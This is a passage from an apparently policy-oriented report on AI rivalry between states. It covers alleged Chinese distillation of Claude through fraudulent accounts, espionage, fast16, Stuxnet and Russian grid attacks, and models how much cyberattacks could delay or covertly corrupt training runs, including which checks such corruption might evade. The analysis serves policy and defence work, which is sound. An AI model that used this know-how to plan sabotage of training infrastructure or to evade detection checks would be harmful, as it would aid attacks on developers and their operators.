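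CNAS recommends that American policymakers hold a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. The recommendation shows that a well-connected think tank considers intervention worth rehearsing, but an exercise is not a plan, and CNAS does not speak for the government. CNAS also does not claim that AGI would by itself give a state global dominance. The state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which could sometimes prove unworkable.

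CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. American analysts thus consider stopping a rival while the United States is ahead, and copying the rival if the United States falls behind.

### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that a company that does this to a competitor's model can acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time" and at a fraction of the cost. Google and OpenAI complained that month of similar campaigns by Chinese companies, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

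The copying company sends many questions and tasks to the model, stores the answers and trains its own model on them. Answers that include the model's reasoning are the most valuable, because a model that learns the steps can apply them to new problems. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so the copiers allegedly work through resellers and large pools of fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese developers and gives a total for five of the cases. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages in the last column are easier to compare.

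| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, as counted by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

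The other two developers allegedly obtained conversations through resellers. SenseTime bought them from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to American models.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two senators. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* gives the letter's figure as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its daily copying after 5 June, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

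Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning systems and work on new model designs, and that Zhipu used it to grade and filter training data. If so, Chinese engineers are using American models to help run their own research, as well as to supply training examples.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution of the campaigns, though the company can see its own traffic better than anyone else can and says it has high confidence. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, because the accused are its competitors and the June letter asked Congress for tighter chip controls and for penalties against developers that distil. Two of the claims are also hard to reconcile. The letter said that Alibaba wanted to bring some of Mythos Preview's abilities to its own models, but the September report says that Anthropic has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview.

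The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI supports the general accusation. It names five of the same developers and adds a sixth, StepFun. The agencies call distillation the core of the developers' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it significantly shortens the time they need to develop a model. This account may not be independent of the American companies' own, since the traffic passed through those companies' systems and they had good reason to share what they found. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 and V3 first appeared. The agencies may mean later versions of the two models.

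China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless. It described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, said American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance but said she had not read the specific reports. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP's request for comment.

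The ministry has a point about double standards. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) notes that Elon Musk, by OpenAI's account, admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train the models of his company xAI. The ministry defends this method of training, but the more serious charge is fraud. It calls the regional limits in American user agreements unfair without specifically answering the claims about false identities and stolen payment cards.

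None of this shows that the Chinese state is doing the copying. The agencies say only that the government was likely aware of it, and some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that the companies were acting for themselves. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed requests to Claude without telling the customers who had made them. One of those customers, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage. Others were engineers building a system for a Chinese police force. An operation controlled by China's security services is unlikely to have sent such material to an American company. The government could still welcome the results of copying that it neither ordered nor supervised.

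As part of the American response, the agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect a customer of copying them, so that the copied answers are less useful. This advice comes closer to tampering with a rival's training than any other public policy of either government. A company that trains on the altered answers may get a worse model without knowing why. The effect resembles a mild integrity attack, but nobody breaks into anything. The copier puts the altered answers into its own training run, and it can avoid the harm by no longer copying.

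### Spying on companies and experts

Governments also use ordinary espionage. Jones (2026), in *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns*, described China-linked attempts to trick American AI policy experts into giving up their passwords, apparently to learn about American strategy and regulation. Beijing routinely denies conducting such cyber operations. The information could help a state predict how Washington would react to an attack on a training run, but preparation for trade talks is a more ordinary explanation.

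An employee committed the best-documented theft from an American AI developer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while pursuing business ventures in China. His lawyers argued that files open to thousands of Google employees were not trade secrets. The files concerned technology for training models, which a country can use for years, rather than the weights of any one model.

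Russia seems to want technology that it can use on the battlefield soon. Anthropic describes a group whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Anthropic is again the only source for most of this. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading AI project, since it can't otherwise compete. There is no public sign so far that Russia has disrupted anyone's AI training.

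The United States spies on technology companies too. In 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showing that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company that now also makes AI chips. The agency was looking for links between Huawei and the Chinese military, and for ways to use Huawei's equipment to get into its customers' networks. American officials replied that they don't pass stolen secrets to American companies to help them compete.

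### Why theft suits a state that is behind

Unlike sabotage, copying makes a trailing state more capable. Its companies can sell products based on the copied model, and its armed forces can use the model.

Developers who copy a rival's models also benefit when that rival succeeds. If the agencies are right that distillation is at the core of Chinese AI development, an attack that ruined the next Claude or GPT would deprive Chinese developers of the next model to copy. This might not prevent an attack, because the security services that would carry it out don't answer to those developers, but it gives some powerful Chinese companies a reason to argue against one.

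Theft can continue as long as it stays hidden, whereas successful sabotage usually prompts the victim to search its systems and shut the intruder out. Even when theft is detected, the response tends to be fairly mild. After accusing Alibaba, Anthropic closed accounts and lobbied Congress. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. A government that wrecked a billion-dollar training run could expect a harsher response.

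IAPS argues that if a trailing country can steal model weights until late in the race, the leader may never gain a large advantage, so the trailing country has no need to attack. If the weights were secure, the trailing country would lose this reason not to attack.

### When copying is no longer enough

Copying keeps a follower a certain time behind. How much that matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose that a copier reproduces the leader's latest abilities after $\tau$ months, and that the leader advances at $v$ times today's pace. The gap in capability, measured in months of progress at today's pace, is then

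$$\text{gap} = v \times \tau$$

With a delay of four months and $v = 1$, the copier is four months behind, which most governments could tolerate. If AI systems took over much of the research and $v$ rose to 5, the same delay would leave it 20 months behind, measured at today's pace of progress. A government that could tolerate a gap of 12 months would lose confidence in copying once $v$ passed 3, even though its spies and engineers were working as well as before.

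The leader can also stop offering its best models to the public. Distillation needs a model that outsiders can query, and Anthropic says it has seen no attempts against Mythos, which the general public can't use. Safeguards on public models also have some effect. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to models that its staff thought were less well protected. A follower that can't copy the best model can settle for a weaker one, as Zhipu did, or a state can try to break in and steal the weights.

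Stolen weights are of limited use without the chips to run them, as IAPS points out. A country with a fifth of the leader's computing power could run about a fifth as many copies of the same model. That may be plenty for writing software or analysing intelligence, but it would be a serious handicap if the contest depended mainly on how many AI researchers or AI hackers each side could run continuously.

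A small change in the previous section's numbers can reverse the choice between theft and sabotage. There, theft removed 15 per cent of the danger and was worth 2.5, while sabotage was worth 2. If a shortage of chips cut that share to 10 per cent, theft would be worth $0.10 \times 20 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and sabotage would be the better option. The two options are worth the same when theft removes 12.5 per cent of the danger.

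American policy may therefore make sabotage more attractive to a rival that fears the American lead. Chip controls make stolen models less useful, and better security makes them harder to steal. Both help to preserve that lead while weakening the rival's reasons to prefer copying. Security that keeps thieves out of a developer would usually keep saboteurs out as well, but it does less to protect the power lines and cooling plants outside. A China that is less afraid and cares mostly about using AI widely would instead respond to a chip shortage by making more chips.

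A state that has stolen from an AI developer might be able to use the same access for sabotage. The Snowden documents on Huawei describe access that the NSA sought for surveillance but could also have used for offensive operations if the president ordered them. At an AI developer, much depends on how the thief got in. Distillation gives a saboteur almost nothing useful, because the copier only sends questions to a public service and never enters the network where training takes place. An expert's stolen password gives access to an email account, which might help an intruder deceive somebody closer to a developer. An intruder who has reached the systems that store the weights is much nearer to the training run, but may be able to read files and not change them.

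As long as a government can steal valuable results from a rival's AI training, it has good reason not to launch an attack that would expose its access. Once those results lose their value, that reason disappears, and the government may already have the access it needs to attack.

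## What has state cyber sabotage achieved so far?

In April 2026, security researchers described fast16, a tool from about 2005 that silently falsified the results of engineering simulations. It is the closest known precedent for an integrity attack on AI training, because simulations and training runs are both long computations whose results nobody can work out by hand. Other state operations have broken machines, cut off electricity or wiped computers, and their effects are easier to measure.

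### Fast16

*Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, was the first public account of the sabotage software Fast16. The only copy researchers have found dates from the summer of 2005. Fast16 altered the results of certain simulation programs while the programs seemed to work normally. It also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would get the same wrong answer. SentinelLABS notes that checking the result on a separate system would have defeated the sabotage.

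SentinelLABS could not establish what kind of simulation Fast16's makers wanted to spoil, but it named three programs as possible targets, which engineers use for crash tests, building design and water flows. A few days later, an independent analyst concluded in Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) that the makers had built the tool around one particular physical process, and that such an operation is almost impossible without knowing virtually every detail of the target. The analyst guessed that the makers wanted a material to look stronger than it was, so that something built from it would fail early.

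In May the security company Symantec identified the process that the Fast16 malware targeted. Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of the three candidate programs, the American LS-DYNA, as a target and added a similar program, AUTODYN. The malware interfered only in simulations of high explosives, and only once the explosives had compressed a material to a density that uranium reaches only inside an imploding nuclear weapon. It then understated the pressure in the material.

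In one variant, the error rose linearly from zero at the threshold density to 99 per cent at twice that density, so a simulation 5 per cent past the threshold would have shown a pressure about 5 per cent too low. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told the journalist Kim Zetter that engineers would probably not have found an error of 1 to 5 per cent unusual. Zetter's article in Zero Day, *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, argues that the false readings would have convinced the engineers that a sound design had failed.

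Symantec is unsure whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or just odd results. In its test, the altered program showed the material compressing more than it really would, which might have made a design look better than it was. Symantec adds that an expert might have noticed the altered figures because they no longer fitted the others. Albright doubts that any of the false numbers were used in a real device. He expects that the engineers wasted time and money on a problem that did not exist, and that their morale suffered.

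The sabotage probably went on for years. Fast16 contains separate instructions for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec's explanation is that the engineers blamed the software and went back to an earlier release, which the attackers then targeted too. If so, the attackers had a continuing source of information about the engineers' software. No public evidence shows that the sabotage delayed the programme.

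The victims may never have found fast16. Its name became public in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. Someone uploaded a copy to a public malware-scanning site that October. A SentinelOne researcher found it there in 2019, but he and a colleague worked out what it did only years later, with help from AI. Even in 2026, almost none of the site's scanners flagged it.

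The earlier calculation about silence depended on $d$, the chance that an attack would have become public by now. Fast16 stayed hidden for two decades, which supports a low $d$ for covert corruption. But a single case can't establish its value, and Fast16's victims had less reason to be suspicious than an AI developer has today. Symantec's Vikram Thakur told Zetter that people in 2005 still mostly trusted their computers.

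### Whose tool, and against whom?

According to Zero Day, nuclear experts are certain the target was Iran. Albright himself was more careful, saying he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria, but thought the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the makers needed all pointed to Iran. His institute's analysis, which appeared in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran a "credible target".

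It is unclear how much nuclear weapons work Iran did after 2003. *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, 2018) uses documents seized by Israel to show that Iran was already deciding in mid-2003 how to disperse the work. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that the work had stopped in 2003, while Israeli and German intelligence believed that Iran had resumed it in 2005. Albright thinks that it continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations but no physical tests. That would have made the simulations a better target for sabotage, because the engineers would have had no test results to check them against.

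If Iran was the target, the sabotage did not end its computer modelling related to nuclear weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) examined such modelling done after 2016.

The attribution to the United States rests mainly on one line in the NSA leak. The leak included a list of software that the agency's hackers might find on a computer they had entered, with advice on how to react so that they would not interfere with another state's operation. The advice for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA evidently knew about the tool and did not treat it as hostile, but the same would be true of an ally's tool.

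The security expert Bruce Schneier judged Fast16 "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin" in Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* said only that it "may have been developed by the United States", and Zetter wrote that the maker was probably the United States, Israel or another ally. Zetter's wording fits the evidence best. It is much more certain that a state was behind Fast16 than which state it was, since few other organisations could have combined knowledge of nuclear weapons design with years of access to a secret programme.

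The Chinese security firm Antiy instead suspects that the disclosure was psychological warfare, and titled its analysis *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*. The disclosure did come while the United States and Israel were bombing and pressuring Iran, and Zetter called it a reminder to Iranian engineers that nothing in their programme is safe from digital sabotage. But SentinelLABS says the discovery came from its own search for early malware of a certain design, and there is no public sign that a government arranged the timing.

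### Stuxnet and the argument over delay

Stuxnet, which Zetter attributes to the United States and Israel, attacked the fast-spinning centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Its makers registered internet addresses for controlling it in November 2005 and tested it in the United States in early 2006. A Dutch agent secretly installed it at Natanz in the autumn of 2007. The first version raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and a later one changed their speed, while the operators saw normal readings.

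The main evidence of damage comes from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, who regularly counted the centrifuges. They found 4,920 enriching uranium in mid-2009 and 3,772 in early 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond linked the decline to Stuxnet and estimated that it had destroyed about 1,000 of almost 9,000 installed machines. They noted that Iran had still kept up its production of enriched uranium, but thought Stuxnet might have succeeded, at least for a while, if the aim was to destroy a limited number of machines without being noticed.

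Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. In 2012 David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of damage circumstantial and calculated that Iran's uranium enrichment capacity grew while Stuxnet was supposedly active. In her view, the attack may even have helped Iran by revealing weaknesses it could then repair.

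A rough calculation shows how far apart these views are. The number of working centrifuges was back to about 4,800 by November 2010, so Natanz was short of about 1,000 machines for roughly a year. If every machine produces the same amount, the lost output is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{4{,}920} \times 52 \text{ weeks} \approx 11 \text{ weeks}$$

Even this is probably too high, because the remaining machines became more productive. To reach 18 months, one has to assume that without Stuxnet Iran would have added and started many more centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. It may have intended to, but it was also short of materials and using an unreliable design. Zetter wrote in *Wired* in 2011 that Natanz normally replaced up to a tenth of its centrifuges every year. At that rate, the plant would have lost some 800 a year without any attack, which helped hide the sabotage at the time and makes it hard to measure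 now.

Stuxnet had spread beyond Natanz and was crashing other computers, which led a small security firm in Belarus to discover it in June 2010 while helping a customer in Iran. Zero Day says the discovery also harmed Iran, because its engineers now had to suspect sabotage whenever a machine failed.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay took Stuxnet as a warning against exaggerated ideas of cyberwar. He argued that turning access into physical damage is so complex that cyber weapons mainly give strong states a little more power over weak ones. He also thought that states find these weapons most attractive when deterrence is working, because they want to do some harm without starting a war. This restraint limits the harm, since an attacker who must stay hidden can't break everything at once. Stuxnet's makers settled for damage that looked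 accidental.

Rebecca Slayton concluded in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, contrary to the common belief that attacking is cheaper than defending. But she estimated that each side valued the stakes at about a hundred times what it spent, so leaders probably gave little weight to the cost. She attributed success in such contests largely to each organisation's skill in understanding and managing its own complicated technology.

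### Attacks that switch things off

Russia's operations against Ukraine provide the best record of cyberattacks meant to stop something from working. The United States has charged officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, over the first three attacks in the table, and Western governments also blame Russia for the attack on Viasat, an American satellite company. The security firm Mandiant attributed the last attack in the table to a GRU unit that had attacked Ukraine's power grid before.

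| Operation | Known preparation | Effect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | At least 6 months | About 225,000 customers lost electricity | 1 to 6 hours |
| Substation near Kyiv, December 2016 | Not firmly established | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity demand | Just over 1 hour |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | More than 2 months | About $10 billion in losses worldwide, by a White House estimate | Days to months |
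| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Not public | Tens of thousands of modems stopped working | Up to several weeks |
| Ukrainian grid, October 2022 | About 4 months | Outage of unpublished size | Not public |

The power cuts ended quickly because engineers could drive to the substations and restore power by hand. In 2019, Joe Slowik of the security firm Dragos argued that the 2016 attackers had also tried to disable equipment that protects the grid, so that the grid would suffer physical damage when engineers switched the power back on. That part failed, apparently because the attackers made mistakes. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders stopped another attack, which officials said could have left about two million people without power.

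NotPetya did far more damage. It spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and made the computers it reached unusable. It also reached many international companies, because they used the software or had networks connected to Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, which took ten days, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The attack also hit companies in Russia, including the state oil company Rosneft.

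The best-timed attack, on Viasat, began about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Viasat supplied internet connections to Ukraine's armed forces, among others, and had to send out almost 30,000 replacement modems. A senior Ukrainian cyber official first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had mainly relied on other channels. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

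In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer studies five Russian operations in Ukraine, including the first two grid attacks and NotPetya, and argues that an attacker can't have speed, intensity and control all at once. Hackers have to work inside systems that somebody else designed and can change at any time. If they hurry, they understand less about how the system will react, but the longer they stay, the more likely someone is to discover them. A larger effect requires reaching more of the system, which also makes discovery more likely and surprises more common.

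The 2015 attack was well controlled, but it took months to prepare and caused only a brief outage. NotPetya was quick and severe, but its makers lost control of it. Maschmeyer concludes that most such operations are too slow, too weak or too unpredictable to bring much strategic benefit. The October 2022 attack is a partial counterexample, since Mandiant estimated that the attackers may have developed the part that cut the power in as little as two months. But it coincided with a wave of missile strikes that did much more damage to the grid.

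A power company can restore its supply after a cyberattack, and Maersk could reinstall its computers, but the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 produced one clear case of permanent loss. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow, which many analysts link to Israel, took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from the Iranian exchange Nobitex and sent it to addresses from which nobody can recover it.

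### How much of this applies to AI training?

Most of these victims depended on equipment that worked again once someone repaired it or switched it back on. An attack that only stops a training run is similarly limited, because the developer can resume from a checkpoint, though the time lost can't be estimated from the grid attacks.

Fast16 is a better precedent for corrupting a training run, but AI developers have an advantage that Iran's engineers lacked. If Albright is right that Iran had given up physical tests, the simulation was the engineers' only evidence about whether a design worked. An AI developer can test the model itself by giving each checkpoint tasks with known answers and comparing the results with predictions based on smaller models. Sabotage that made a model much worse at everything would probably show up, although the developer might not recognise it as sabotage. Behaviour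 that appears only in circumstances the attacker chose could go undetected.

The remedy SentinelLABS suggests for fast16, repeating the calculation on a separate computer, is also harder to apply to AI training. Repeating a simulation is usually affordable, but repeating a whole training run would cost about as much as the original. Developers can repeat short stretches of a run, and they already have a reason to check the arithmetic because chips occasionally make silent errors.

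The nearest counterpart to fast16 may be sabotage of a developer's experiments. Researchers train many small models to decide which design or data to use for the large one. Like the Iranian engineers, they might abandon a good idea because of a false result, without seeing a broken machine or a missing file. Epoch AI estimates that experiments take up most of the research computing budget, so an attacker would have many targets. But repeating a small experiment elsewhere takes much less computing than repeating a final run, and developers usually rely on an important finding only after it has held up in several experiments.

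The greatest obstacle is probably how much the attacker would have to know. The makers of fast16 had to keep up with commercial programs that changed only occasionally, and the physics of uranium did not change. Once they knew which false pressure they wanted, they could adapt the tool to each new version. Frontier developers write much of their own training software and change it constantly. Their researchers often can't predict how a change will affect the finished model, and an outsider would find it harder still. In Slayton's terms, constant change demands skill from both sides, because the defenders also have trouble keeping track of what runs on their machines. An attacker with continuing access to the developer's code and messages would have a much better chance than one who broke in once.

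Past sabotage campaigns also took longer to prepare than many training runs last. Stuxnet's makers began preparing in late 2005, and the clearest signs of damage date from late 2009. On that timetable, a government that wanted to spoil a run in late 2026 would have had to start in late 2022, around when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and could not have known which run to target. The grid attacks needed much less time, but still took half a year. An attacker therefore has to prepare against the developer rather than a particular run, and hope that its access lasts until there is a run worth attacking. This is called prepositioning, and American agencies accuse the Chinese group Volt Typhoon of doing it in US infrastructure.

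Slow sabotage suited the campaign against Iran, which, according to Zero Day, aimed to buy time for negotiations. A government that fears an AI breakthrough within months needs a large effect soon. If Maschmeyer is right, it would probably have to accept less control over the attack, and so a greater risk of hitting other tenants of the same data centre. However, a delay of eleven weeks, which made little difference at Natanz because the nuclear programme had been running for decades, could change who leads a close AI race.

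The attackers in all these cases also had stronger relevant skills than their victims. Iran was using an outdated centrifuge design and, by Albright's account, its weapons scientists lacked some of the knowledge they needed. The United States and China are much more evenly matched, and there is no publicly confirmed case of a state corrupting the research of a technological equal. If Lindsay is right that cyber weapons favour the strong, either country would be less likely to succeed against the other than the United States and Israel were against Iran.

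Suspicion of the kind that followed Stuxnet might harm an AI developer more than it harmed Iran. Each generation of models builds on what the developer learned from earlier experiments, whereas a damaged centrifuge doesn't make the next one worse. A developer that found an intruder with the power to alter its results would have to decide which of several years' findings it could still trust, even if the intruder had changed nothing.

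## How much could a cyberattack delay or damage a training run?

Large training runs are often interrupted even when nobody attacks them. In 2024 Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, an average of one every 2 hours and 47 minutes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, attributes 47 of them to planned maintenance and deliberate changes and classes the other 419 as unexpected. The run still spent more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time on useful training.

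An attack that only stops a training run adds to a problem that engineers already deal with several times a day. An attack that breaks equipment or corrupts the result without being noticed is harder to recover from.

### Runs that stop every day anyway

Developers used to lose far more time than Meta did. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes a run that should have taken about 25 days but took 57 because of failures.

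*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, kept a three-month training job on 9,600 chips productive for up to 97 per cent of the time. Its system saves a checkpoint after every training step, which slows the work by less than 0.9 per cent. It also keeps spare machines ready and returns to an earlier version of the code when a recent change may have caused a fault.

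*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta reached 95 to 97 per cent on about 32,000 chips. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions. The engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in smaller jobs to test their diagnostic tool, which identified the right machine in 97.8 per cent of cases.

Larger clusters are harder to keep running. With 100,000 chips, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent, for training. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that connects the chips, cites a similar estimate that even if each network link failed only once in five years on average, the first failure would probably stop the job within half an hour.

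Meta responded by dividing the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that when a chip fails, only its group drops out. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3, which raises productive time from 44 to 80 per cent. A run that needs 90 days of computation would then take about 113 days instead of about 200, a saving of roughly three months. Few attacks that only stop a run would delay it that long. However, these figures come from companies describing their own systems, and Meta judged the effect on the model's quality by extrapolating from experiments on 256 chips.

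### What a forced stop costs

Suppose a run needs 90 days of computation and saves a checkpoint every hour, and an attacker forces it to stop once a day. On average, the stop comes halfway between two checkpoints and destroys half an hour of work. If restarting takes another hour and a half, each day has 22 productive hours, and the run takes 98 days instead of 90.

More generally, if a run needs $T_0$ days and suffers $n$ stops a day, with $h$ hours between checkpoints and $R$ hours for each restart, it takes

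$$T = \frac{T_0}{1 - n\,(h/2 + R)/24}$$

The table compares the run above with one that saves its state at every step, as ByteDance does, and restarts in 10 minutes, as Meta can.

| Forced stops per day | Hourly checkpoints, 1.5-hour restart | Checkpoint at every step, 10-minute restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 days | 91 days |
| 3 | 120 days | 92 days |
| 6 | 180 days | 94 days |

An attacker is unlikely to manage six stops a day for months, because the developer would investigate and shut the intruder out. That response could delay the run more than the stops did, since a developer that recognises an attack may keep the run offline until it trusts its network again. Two weeks offline would delay the run more than one forced stop every day. After the NotPetya attack, Maersk needed ten days just to reinstall its computers.

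An intruder might also disable hundreds of machines at once, far more than ordinary faults usually do. ByteDance keeps four spare machines for a job on 1,024, which is enough for all but the worst 1 per cent of ordinary faults.

An intruder might delete the checkpoints, which a chip failure leaves intact. If the newest surviving copy comes from a weekly backup that can't be reached from the training network, the developer loses an average of three and a half days of training, and at most seven. If no copy survives, the developer loses the whole run.

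星島頭條's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes a criminal case in Beijing in which an engineer wiped 89 terabytes of another department's files in September 2024. Maintenance staff noticed only after 17 hours. By then the company had lost training material collected over several years and models still in development, and it had to halt training and work on recovering the data. Prosecutors concluded that the engineer wanted storage space for an outsider's project, so the deletion was not meant as sabotage. A frontier developer probably keeps better backups, but the case shows why the survival of those backups matters more than how many chips an attacker can stop.

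### Broken equipment and lost power

A cyberattack can destroy machinery. Stuxnet did, and in a 2007 test, American government researchers wrecked a large diesel generator through its controls. Such attacks are much rarer than those that only stop computers, and a Russian attempt to physically damage Ukraine's grid in 2016 failed.

The electrical equipment at a large data centre would be especially hard to replace. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and industry surveys in 2024 and 2025 found an average wait of more than two years in the United States. An owner that had spares, could borrow a transformer or could bring in generators would recover much sooner. Otherwise, the site could be without power for months, even if none of its chips were damaged.

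But the run doesn't have to wait for the building. A developer that still has its checkpoint can continue elsewhere if it has the chips. Suppose that $N$ equal sites share a run, that the run has $D$ days left, and that one site drops out for good. The remaining sites finish the work late by

$$\text{delay} = \frac{D}{N-1}$$

If a training run has 45 days left, losing one of two sites delays it by 45 days, losing one of four by 15 days, and losing one of ten by 5 days. A developer can shorten the delay by taking chips away from its experiments or its customers. Epoch AI found that final training runs use a minority of the research computing budget, which suggests that developers would often have plenty of chips to reassign, though their research would suffer.

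Distance is one limit on how widely developers can spread a single training run. Meta's cluster of 100,000 chips fills several neighbouring buildings. Signals take about 30 times as long to travel between buildings as within a rack, so Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one building and sends only gradients between buildings. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across multiple data centres.

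Dispersing data centres, as RAND advises, helps protect against the loss of a building. It helps less against an intruder in the software, because all the sites run the same code and exchange results at every step. Neighbouring buildings may also depend on the same power lines, and each additional site gives the developer more machines, staff and suppliers to protect.

### Errors that nobody notices

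Computer chips occasionally return a wrong number without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. These errors show how a training run might behave if someone tampered with it. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such errors, notes that Meta attributed six of the interruptions in Llama 3's training to them, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

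On Meta's later run with 32,000 chips, silent errors and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, about 5 per cent of the total. They came from only seven machines, but tracing each cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped to enormous values, and engineers worked backwards from those parameters to the faulty machine. Developers can therefore find a very small fault if its effects are large enough.

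Subtle errors are harder to detect. Wan and colleagues point out that training tolerates small mistakes, which can hide a fault, and that pooling gradients spreads one machine's error to all the others. A diagnostic tool from the chip maker Nvidia caught only 70 per cent of silent errors at ByteDance. Both companies therefore run identical calculations more than once and compare the results. This can catch a chip that miscalculates occasionally, but it would not expose altered code that gives every machine the same wrong answer, as fast16 did when engineers checked their work on a colleague's computer.

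The damage from corruption depends mostly on when the developer discovers it. If the developer discovers on day 60 of a 90-day run that corruption began on day 20, it has to go back to day 20 and loses 40 days of training. To do that, it needs a checkpoint from day 20 and a way to tell when the corruption began. Without both, it may have to start again and lose all 60 days.

Diagnosing a failure also takes time. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with newly introduced chips, lists a failure that wasted only 0.4 days of training but took 11 days to trace to unsuitable settings. New chips break down more often, so a developer that has just switched to them would have more ordinary faults to rule out before it suspected sabotage. Some Chinese developers are making this switch under American export controls.

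Regular testing limits the loss. Suppose that a developer tests its model every $D$ days, and that each test has a chance $q$ of revealing the corruption. On average, the corruption then lasts

$$D\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right) \text{ days}$$

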